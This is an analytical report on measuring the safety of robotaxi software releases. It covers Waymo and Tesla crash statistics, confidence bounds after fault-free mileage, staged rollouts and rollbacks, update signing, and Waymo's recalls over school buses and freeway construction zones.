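Waymo's cars may drive on easier roads. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's location weighting partly corrects for this, but neighboring streets can have different limits, and neither analysis had data on how many miles people drive on roads with each speed limit. Both analyses leave out freeways, so they can't show how safely Waymo's cars drive there. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo, because crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'.

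Another objection is that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old ones. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say Waymo's lower crash rate mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. That would explain a reduction of roughly 12%. In insurance data reported in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's injury claims over 25.3 million miles were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones. Waymo took part in that research, but the small difference between the two figures suggests that vehicle age explains little of the reduction.

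Empty cars are a more serious complication, because they have nobody aboard to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good answer for crash rates, but empty cars also add traffic. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If each passenger mile takes two vehicle miles, an 82% reduction per vehicle mile becomes 64% per passenger mile, compared with a private car that never drives empty. The reduction would be larger compared with a human taxi, since taxis also drive empty between fares.

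The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo responds that this average reflects how dangerous the roads are now, and that nobody has mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but warn that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

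Other developers publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang avoided the need for mileage by comparing types of crash, which shows how the cars crash but not how often. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Most of the driverless crashes were Waymo's, and without them the result was similar but very uncertain.

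### The rule of three

A fleet with no fatal crashes may be safe, or it may have been lucky. If the true rate is $\lambda$ fatal crashes per mile and crashes are independent, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ miles without an event, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$ events per mile. They call this the rule of three.

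*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate for human drivers in the US at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. If the human rate is 1.26, a fleet would need to drive $3/(1.26\times10^{-8})$, or about 238 million miles, without a death to show that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 78% chance of at least one death over that distance, and so of failing this test.

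The IIHS data allow a closer comparison with Waymo than the national rate, which includes freeways and counts people killed. In the cities and years that IIHS studied, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

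Waymo has driven twice that far, but one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell, and was hit by another car whose driver fled, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The rule of three applies only when there have been no fatal crashes, but the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the fatal crash rate of about $4.7/n$ after one fatal crash and $7.8/n$ after three.

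Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately, but includes them in its total of about three crashes with serious injury or death. If only one was fatal, the upper limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate of 2.2, but if all three were, the limit is 2.9. Whether the limit falls below the human rate therefore depends on one or two crashes. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

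### What one release can show

Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week. An earlier edition of Waymo's data gave 220.6 million miles through March 2026, so the cars covered 50.7 million in the following 13 weeks. Suppose that a release stays in service for six weeks and that every car runs it from the first day. The six weeks are an assumption, and a gradual rollout would reduce the mileage. The release would then cover 24 million miles:

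| Crash outcome | Human rate per million miles | Crashes in 24 million miles at the human rate | At Waymo's average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.022 | 0.5 | Not published |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 39 | 7 |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 90 | 16 |

By the rule of three, 24 million miles without a serious-injury crash would show that the rate is below 0.125 per million miles, which is lower than the human rate of 0.21. A release as good as Waymo's average would have a 77% chance of driving that far without one. But six weeks without a fatal crash would show almost nothing, because human drivers would often have none over the same distance. At the present mileage, the test for fatal crashes would take about 34 weeks.

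Waymo's two latest editions allow a rough test of this kind. The figures imply a total of about three serious-injury crashes by March and still about three by June, a three-month period in which human drivers would have had roughly ten. The count may still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report, but the most recent software does not seem to have been much worse than earlier versions.

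It is much harder to tell whether one release is slightly worse than the last. If the injury rate rises by a quarter, a release will have about 20 injury crashes instead of 16. But even if the true rate stays the same, a release will have 20 or more about one time in five. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only at about 24 crashes, an increase of half. Even a doubling of the serious injury rate would usually go unnoticed, because the expected number per release would rise only from about 0.3 to 0.5.

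Waymo defends combining data from its software releases by arguing that dividing the miles into smaller groups makes each result less certain, and that safety researchers often combine several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as emergency braking. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring the effect of Waymo's service as a whole, but the combined result doesn't show whether the release now in the cars is as safe as the average.

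A larger fleet would cover the necessary miles sooner. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. A fleet of that size might drive 20 million miles a week and reach the 136 million needed for the fatal-crash test in about seven weeks. But a bad release would also cause harm five times as quickly.

### When an earlier release's miles count

A strict assessor would restart the mileage count with every release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes this position, accepting test miles as support for a reliability claim only about the software version that was driving. Some industrial safety standards have a similar rule. But Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that small changes only rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old record must have some value, though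 it is difficult to decide how much.

Some researchers use conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed largely at City, University of London. They start with a few beliefs that engineers can defend, then make the most pessimistic assumption that fits them. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires them to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which nobody can justify for a new car.

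Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any driving, that a car meets a target of one fatal event per 10 billion miles. They want to be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than one per 100 million, roughly the human rate. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt lies just above that limit, where it takes the most miles to dispel. After $n$ miles without a death, confidence is

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

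where $\theta$ is the initial confidence (0.9), $\varepsilon$ is the target rate and $p$ is the limit. It reaches 95% after about 75 million miles, whereas the rule of three requires 300 million. The saving comes entirely from the initial confidence. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the car again needs about 300 million miles, and if it is 0.95, the car needs none. One of the method's developers makes a similar point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, saying that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

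Now suppose the old release, A, has driven $n_A$ miles without a death and the new one, B, has driven $n_B$. The engineers have the same 90% confidence in each, and they also believe with probability $\varphi$ that B is no worse than A. If $\varphi$ is greater than $\theta$, the lowest confidence in B that fits these beliefs is approximately

$$\frac{(\varphi+\theta-1)\,e^{-\varepsilon(n_A+n_B)}}{(\varphi+\theta-1)\,e^{-\varepsilon(n_A+n_B)}+(1-\varphi)\,e^{-pn_B}+(\varphi-\theta)\,e^{-p(n_A+n_B)}}$$

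The first term in the denominator is for the case where both releases meet the target. The last is for the case where both are too dangerous, and A's clean miles soon make it negligible. The middle term is for an excellent A followed by a dangerous B. Only B's own miles can reduce this term, because A's record would look the same whether B was safe or dangerous.

If the engineers are 95% confident that the new release, B, is no worse than the old one, A ($\varphi=0.95$), and A has driven 300 million clean miles, B needs about 19 million clean miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in five weeks. If they are only 80% confident, a related formula gives about 90 million, more than if they had ignored A altogether. More clean miles for A can also increase the number B needs. At three billion for A, the 19 million rises to about 42 million, because A is by then almost certainly excellent, so in the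 worst case B is dangerous.

Crash records from earlier software count as evidence for a new release only if the new release is very probably no worse. Salako and colleagues suggest basing that probability on how often similar changes have made systems less reliable. If 19 of 20 comparable updates were no worse than the versions they replaced, 95% would be a reasonable estimate. But a few weeks of crash data are rarely enough to tell whether an update was slightly worse, so a developer would have trouble compiling that history. It would have to rely mainly on comparing releases in simulation, and the estimate would share the weaknesses of those tests.

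Improving one part of the software can make the whole car less safe. Suppose an old policy proposes 100 dangerous paths and the validation layer catches 95, so five get through. A new policy proposes only 50, but the layer often misses paths of their kind and catches only 40, so ten get through.

Even when a new release is certain to be better than the old one, some ways of using the old release's record to assess it are unjustified. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the old system's range of likely failure rates as the starting estimate for the new one gives results that are too optimistic. The new release may have replaced a fault that causes crashes often with one that causes them less often, which takes longer to detect. Five million miles without a crash nearly rule out a fault that causes one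 every million miles on average, because the chance of such a record would be under 1%. With a fault that causes a crash every 10 million miles, the chance would be 61%.

All these examples assume a record with no deaths. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records with a few failures, which any large fleet will eventually have.

A developer can also limit the risk while it gathers evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose using each period of safe driving to justify a somewhat larger amount of driving next. In a simplified version, engineers are 90% sure that a release has no dangerous fault, but assume nothing about how often such a fault would cause a crash. Before any driving, the chance of a crash from such a fault could be as high as 10%. After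 a million miles without a crash, the chance is at most about 2.6% over the next million miles and 0.4% over the next 100,000.

### A good average can contain a repeated failure

A fleet's crash rate is an average over every situation it meets, weighted by how often each occurs, so it can barely change even when a rare situation becomes much more dangerous. Suppose one situation makes up 0.01% of Waymo's miles and is as risky as the average mile, until a new release makes injury crashes there 100 times as frequent. The fleet's injury rate rises by about 1%, from 0.674 to 0.681 per million miles. The fleet's advantage over human drivers falls from 82.1% to 81.9%, a change too small to notice.

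Waymo can have a low crash rate and still have repeated trouble with school buses and construction zones. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no Phoenix crash related to freeway construction.

Koopman and Widen argue that "safer than a human driver" is too simple a standard, partly because it allows unreasonably dangerous behavior in particular situations and can shift risk from one group to another. According to Infobae, Koopman also holds that overall safety figures can be used for public relations and to play down unusual cases. By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, is quoted in Smart Cities Dive as saying that people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles and not overreact to a viral video or an isolated incident.

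Both positions make sense for different decisions. The average is the better guide to whether robotaxis should replace human driving in a city, since a fleet that prevents hundreds of injuries is worth having even if it has some faults. But the average is a poor reason to leave a known fault alone, because the developer could fix it and keep the benefit.

Breaking the average down by type of crash helps, but rates based on few crashes can mislead. The IIHS data showed a cyclist crash rate 19% higher for Waymo than for human drivers, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's latest data, which cover far more miles, show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. Waymo's 11 crash types don't include stopped school buses or construction zones, so its table can't show a problem with either.

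### Near misses and traffic violations

Most dangerous mistakes don't cause a crash, so crash counts miss most of them. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, meets a stopped school bus every 5,000 miles, and illegally passes 2% of them. That is 800 buses and 16 illegal passes a week. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child, the fleet will go about 12 years between injuries on average. The developer could find this fault within days by looking for illegal passes, but might never find it from crash records.

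Developers can also compare releases by counting violations. In six weeks, the fleet would meet 4,800 buses. If a new release passed 1% of them illegally instead of 2%, violations would fall from about 96 to 48, far more than chance would explain. The same improvement would reduce the expected number of injured children from about 0.01 to 0.005, a difference too small to detect in six weeks of crash records.

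Near misses, such as coming within half a meter of a cyclist, can reveal dangerous driving that breaks no traffic law, but they are harder to interpret. A release that steers more precisely might pass closer to parked cars without hitting them more often, while one that brakes late but in time might have few near misses until the road is wet. A developer should check that its definition of a near miss predicts crashes, and check again when the driving changes. It also needs to count how often the cars meet each situation, because 16 violations in 800 encounters are much worse than 16 in 80,000.

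The records have to show what kind of mistake occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe an on-board safety monitor that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. The total alone doesn't distinguish between these, and Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such data can be dangerously optimistic.

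Outsiders have little of this information. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want every developer to report its mileage by month and location. If developers also reported the software release involved in each crash, and their violations per encounter with school buses and closed lanes, outsiders could see, well before anyone was hurt, whether an update had fixed a fault.

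## How an update reaches the fleet and how it can be withdrawn

After approving a release, the developer has to install it in thousands of cars without leaving any of them half updated. It usually starts with a few cars, in case the release has a fault that the tests missed. If a fault appears, the developer can return the cars to the previous release. It can also restrict where they drive, sometimes within hours.

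### From the server to a parked car

Suppose a developer has retrained a policy to recognize fallen cones. Before sending it out, the developer packages the policy's parameters with the ordinary code, maps and sensor settings that have to match them. Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, warn against installing these parts separately. A new planner may need information that an old map doesn't contain, and the car could then drive dangerously even though each part works on its own.

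Next, the developer signs the package by using a secret key to compute a number from it, called a digital signature. The car checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered even one parameter on the way. The check proves where the package came from, but it doesn't test whether the policy in it drives well.

The package then travels over a mobile network or Wi-Fi. Alpamayo 1.5's parameters, which take up 22 gigabytes, would take about an hour to download at 50 megabits a second. Developers can save time by sending only the differences from the old release. This probably helps less with a neural network than with ordinary code, because retraining can change nearly every parameter slightly. If the connection drops, the car keeps what it has already downloaded and resumes later.

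After checking the signature, the car confirms that the package is compatible with its hardware and that the car has enough battery power and storage. It writes the new release to a spare section of its storage and leaves the current release untouched. Once parked, the car switches to the new section and restarts.

Keeping two copies of the driving software protects the car if it loses power during an update. If the car lost power while overwriting its only copy, it might not start again. With two copies, the car checks the new release before changing the setting that selects which copy to run, so if the power fails before that change, the car starts with the old release.

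After restarting, the car can run quick tests, such as checking whether the policy produces paths on time, and switch back to the previous release if they fail. It also reports which release it is running, so the developer knows which cars still have the old fault.

### Returning to an earlier release

Some faults appear only after the car has passed these tests. Late on October 23, 2021, Tesla sent new software to an early-access group of customers. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), owners were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking by the next morning. Tesla explained that when a car woke from certain standby modes, two of its chips could lose communication with each other, and the software then misjudged the speed of nearby vehicles.

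Within hours, Tesla canceled the release on cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it turned off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. It tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had the fix.

This recovery was quick, but turning off emergency braking removed a protection. That was reasonable as a temporary measure with a driver at the wheel. A driverless car must be able to brake for obstacles, so its developer would have to restore the old release or stop the service.

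Restoring the old release also brings back the faults that the new one fixed. In the earlier example, withdrawing the release that fixed 80 failures and introduced 30 would remove the 30 but bring back the 80. The old policy may also be incompatible with a newer map, so the developer has to restore the matching map.

If cars can return to earlier software, an attacker could make them install an old release with a known weakness. Uptane, a public standard for securing vehicle updates, guards against this by giving each release a counter, and the car refuses any release whose counter is lower than that of its current version. A developer that wants to return to an old release could sign it again with a higher counter.

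### A few cars first

In a staged release, the developer updates a small group of cars, watches them for a while, and then updates larger groups. A small first group usually reveals common faults but often misses rare ones. A fault that causes incidents at random, once every $m$ miles on average, has a $1-e^{-n/m}$ chance of causing at least one in the group's first $n$ miles.

Take a fleet that drives four million miles a week, about as much as Waymo's. If 1% of the cars get the new release, they cover 40,000 miles in the first week. If 10% have it in the second week, they cover 400,000:

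| Average miles between incidents | Chance of seeing one in week 1 | Chance of seeing one in week 2 | Incidents per week in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99.97% | Almost 100% | 800 |
| 100,000 | 33% | 98% | 40 |
| 1 million | 4% | 33% | 4 |
| 10 million | 0.4% | 4% | 0.4 |

A fault that causes a crash every million miles has a 64% chance of going undetected in both weeks, and would then cause about four crashes a week. To have a 95% chance of detecting it, the developer would have to limit the release to the first 1% of cars for about 75 weeks, while the rest of the fleet went without its improvements.

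Developers therefore need to base the decision to stop an update on more frequent events. Bhattacharjee and Shi suggest unexpected braking and system restarts, and recommend comparing updated cars with the rest of the fleet. If cars on the old release brake hard once every 100 miles, the first group should brake hard about 400 times in a week. That count would typically vary by about 20 by chance, so 460 would be a good reason to stop. Comparing cars in the same city during the same week helps rule out rain or holiday traffic as the explanation.

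But a car that smoothly passes a stopped school bus may trigger none of these alarms. The first group of cars also has to encounter the situations that would reveal a fault. If a release goes from 1% of cars to all of them in July, the cars running it may not encounter a school bus on a normal school run until the whole fleet has it.

Tesla, which has many more cars, released version 15 to a first wave of customers in November 2026 and planned a wide release for December, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, wrote that version 15 is 25 times safer than version 14, but that the difference shows up only over millions of miles. Tesla hasn't explained how it measured this. If he is right about the mileage, an update that made the cars less safe could be just as hard to notice.

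Tesla has 1.7 million paying customers for this software, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). If 1% of them each drove 200 miles a week on a new release, they would cover 3.4 million miles a week, nearly as much as Waymo's whole fleet. Most of these cars have a driver who must supervise, so many faults would lead to a driver taking over rather than a crash. This makes Tesla's first stage much more informative, but it also relies on customers to catch mistakes.

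### One owner or many

Waymo owns its cars, so it can update them when they return to a depot and keep any that miss an update out of service. The time an update takes to reach all affected cars still varies a lot. A fix for collisions with chains and gates, released in November 2024, took about seven weeks to reach all 1,212 affected cars, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. The school bus update took 12 days in November 2025 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In June 2026, Waymo updated 3,871 cars in 13 days to improve how they handled freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

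The fleet had more than tripled by then, so the number of cars doesn't seem to limit how fast an update reaches them. Waymo may have released the slower update in longer stages, or waited to include it in routine work. A full depot can also cause delays, especially if a car needs its sensors recalibrated by hand.

Private owners have more control over when their cars update. According to *Software Updates*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, a car usually needs Wi-Fi to download a release, although Tesla sometimes uses the mobile network. The car must be in Park during installation, which often takes about 30 minutes. Owners can choose a time, reschedule, or let the car install updates automatically at 2 a.m. when it is parked at home with more than 10% of its battery left. If the owner is driving at the scheduled time, the car cancels the update.

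Owners can't return to an earlier software version themselves, though Tesla returned cars to one remotely in 2021. Owners can choose "Advanced" to get releases sooner or "Standard" to wait until others have installed them. Waiting leaves known faults in the car for longer, but it gives Tesla time to withdraw a bad release before it reaches everyone.

Tesla's 2021 correction reached nearly every car within days, but those owners had volunteered for early software and were probably quicker than most to install the correction. If 1% of Tesla's 1.7 million customers still lacked an urgent fix after a month, about 17,000 cars would still have the fault, roughly four times Waymo's fleet. The supervising driver makes the delay less dangerous in most of them. A company that sold driverless cars to the public couldn't count on a supervising driver, and might have to stop a car from driving itself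 until its owner installed the fix.

### Cars with different computers

A fleet may also need several versions of the same release. Many older Teslas have a computer called Hardware 3, which can't run the full version 14 policy. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in December 2026 that Hardware 3 has about one-eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4. For these cars, Tesla used distillation to make version 14 Lite, whose network is roughly 15% of the original size, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's two defunct flagship models are getting a big upgrade* (2026).

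Tesla's Hardware 3 cars had remained on version 12.6 since early 2025. When version 14 Lite arrived in June 2026, Tesla sent it to early-access customers first and planned to expand the release over several weeks, depending on their feedback (Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket*). In September, older Model S and Model X cars with the same computer still had not received it, apparently because Tesla had to test it separately on those models. Some drivers with version 14 Lite reported large improvements, while others reported new hesitation or braking for no reason.

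Differences in hardware can delay safety fixes as well as new features. In March 2023, Tesla began sending out a recall remedy for its driver-assistance software, but according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*, the remedy wasn't yet available for cars with an older NVIDIA processor.

A developer whose cars use two kinds of computer therefore has two driving policies to test, and safe miles driven by one are only indirect evidence about the other. If the smaller policy learned from the larger one, both may make the same mistake, so having two does little to protect the fleet against it.

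### What a developer can change without a new policy

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. When Waymo filed the recall on May 6, it was still developing the final remedy.

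The restriction made a dangerous encounter less likely, but the cars still had the policy that had slowed down without stopping. If a water main burst on a dry day, the weather controls might not apply. Other quick changes have similar limits:

| Quick change | What it can deal with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the map | A known hazard in a known place | The same hazard elsewhere |
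| Marking an affected area | A local event, such as a power cut | Events the staff haven't heard about |
| Limiting speed or road type | Faults that are worst on fast roads | The same faults on permitted roads |
| Suspending service | Almost any driving fault | Riders lose the service, and cars on the road still need somewhere safe to stop |

Lowering a car's top speed from 40 to 25 mph cuts its hard-braking distance from about 20 meters to 8. That leaves more room to stop when the software detects hazards late, but doesn't help when the software interprets the scene wrongly. Waymo's freeway suspension of November 2026 limits the type of road its cars can use while the company works on a remedy.

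Some faults need a new policy because they could occur almost anywhere. On May 8, 2026, an officer directing traffic signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward into a collision. A map can't mark in advance every intersection where police will direct traffic, so the car has to keep following an officer's instruction when it can no longer see the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on November 6, almost six months after the collision.

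Maps and software sometimes have to change together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers Waymo cars with software from before May 29 and maps from before June 4, which suggests the full remedy required updating both. Even a quick map edit needs testing, because closing one road on the map sends the cars down others.

### The same error in every car

Suppose each of 4,000 cars has a one-in-10,000 chance of stopping in the road each hour. If the failures are independent, one car stops every two and a half hours on average, and the chance of 100 stopping at once is practically zero. Now suppose all the cars run a release with a fault that stops every car when a certain condition occurs, and that condition has a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring each hour. The average number of stopped cars is the same, but about once every 14 months the whole fleet stops together, which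 engineers call a common-cause failure.

Staged release helps when a fault appears early, but not when it appears only on a particular date, because every car may have the release by then. A developer can limit the damage by leaving some cars on the previous release for longer, although those cars will keep its known faults. It can also avoid changing the driving policy, the validation layer and the emergency stopping software all at once, so that a new error in one is less likely to affect the others.

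Someone who tampered with a release could make it behave normally until it had reached every car. The developer therefore has to protect the release before the first car receives it. If one secret key is enough to approve software, whoever steals that key can send any software to the whole fleet.

Uptane divides control over updates between two servers. The image repository stores approved software, which staff sign with keys kept offline, for example on a device in a safe. The director repository selects the software for each car and signs these instructions automatically. The car's main update computer accepts only software that both repositories have approved. An attacker who controls only the director repository can't add new software, but might hold back a fix or combine approved programs that don't work together.

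Uptane's deployment advice suggests requiring three of four keys to approve software, so that stealing one key isn't enough to approve a malicious update. It also recommends that the director's instructions expire quickly, perhaps after a day, which limits how long an attacker can pass off an old instruction as current. Some small computers in a car can check only the director's signature and are easier to attack.

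These safeguards do not stop a developer from signing a bad release. Uptane does not cover malicious code hidden in a package before the developer signs it, and its checks would also accept a driving policy that had learned to ignore school buses. Separate reviews of code and training data would make tampering harder, as would having a second team rebuild the package and compare the results. Developers still have to find driving mistakes through testing.

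If thieves obtain the keys, Uptane recommends updating the vehicles by hand, because the developer may not be able to tell whether a remote update has removed the attacker's software. Waymo could do that at its depots over days or weeks. Tesla would have to persuade owners to bring in their cars, and some would keep driving them in the meantime.

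## Updates that did not cure the fault

An update can reach every car in a fleet without correcting the mistake that prompted it. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in the fall of 2025 and drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026. Waymo updated all the affected cars both times, but both kinds of mistake happened again. Its recall filings explain fairly well how the two faults arose, but there is much less evidence about why the mistakes continued after the updates.

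### How the school bus fault began

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away along the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

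Waymo's engineers found a cause in October while analyzing a rise in such events, according to the company's recall filing 25E084, published by NHTSA. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

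By this account, the August release introduced the fault, because the cars had not behaved this way before. But the new predictions caused harm only in combination with the priority-vehicle feature, which was older. Engineers who tested the prediction change by itself could have found nothing wrong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
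| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has the release |
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later links to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent fix |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Waymo cars pass school buses in Austin again |
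| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy worked |

Waymo took about four weeks to extend the August release to most of its cars, and the first event it links to the fault came about a week later. Schools in Texas and Georgia were open for nearly all of those four weeks, so either the cars that got the release early never passed a school bus illegally or nobody noticed.

The November update stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying still for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on November 14, and of no collisions. In December, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

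### Violations after the remedy

The Austin school district disagreed. It had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, The Robot Report writes, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off times. On November 24, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the request, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

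Those five passes are weak evidence against the update, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17 and some of the cars may have had the old software. Old software can't explain the January passes. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's total had reached 24 by then, even though Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December. One of the new cases was the January 12 event, in which a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer. Another, on January 14, involved a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB.

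Excluding Thanksgiving and the winter break, the five additional passes came in about four and a half school weeks. At the earlier rate, Austin would have had six to ten in that time, depending on whether the first 19 were spread across the whole term or came mostly after the August release had reached the fleet. The update may have cut the rate in Austin by up to half or done very little, and the numbers are too small to tell which.

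NHTSA's query of November 2026 covers 2,895 cars. The agency refers to a large number of reported incidents, most of them after November 17, 2025, but gives no total. The later incidents show that the remedy didn't end the violations. But "most" doesn't show whether the rate per mile fell, because the fleet drove nearly eight times as many miles after the remedy as in the two months before it. It drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025, and about 140 million in the 35 or so school weeks that followed, at four million miles a week. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate per mile, about 89% of the incidents would have come after the remedy. If only 51% did, the rate had fallen by almost nine-tenths.

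Waymo replied in The Straits Times that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is fairly strong evidence of progress. If Austin alone had still been recording one violation a week, the chance of recording none in 20 school weeks would be about one in 500 million. But it also suggests that the improvement came from a later change rather than the update Waymo had reported as the remedy.

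A citation also requires somebody to catch the car. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching. Waymo found the first event in its filing through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. The company therefore has a better measure than the one it quotes. NHTSA has asked how many stopped school buses each car has encountered, and with that number Waymo could publish the share its cars passed illegally before and after each update.

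### Closed freeway lanes in the spring

Waymo began carrying riders on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its filing on construction zones, also published by NHTSA, describes 13 times that its cars entered such zones in spring 2026. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had adopted operational measures, including better awareness of planned closures.

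These measures didn't prevent the next incidents. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and continued through active construction. Waymo says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, whose car drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit, says it sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights. Waymo stopped freeway rides and told SFist (2026) that it was working recent technical lessons into its software and expected to resume them soon.

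The recall covered 3,871 cars and software dating back to March 2022. Unlike in the school bus filing, Waymo does not name a release that introduced the fault. The fault had most likely existed for years and became dangerous once the company added freeways to the operational design domain (ODD). If so, comparing each release with the one before it would not have revealed the fault, because every release would have failed in the same way.

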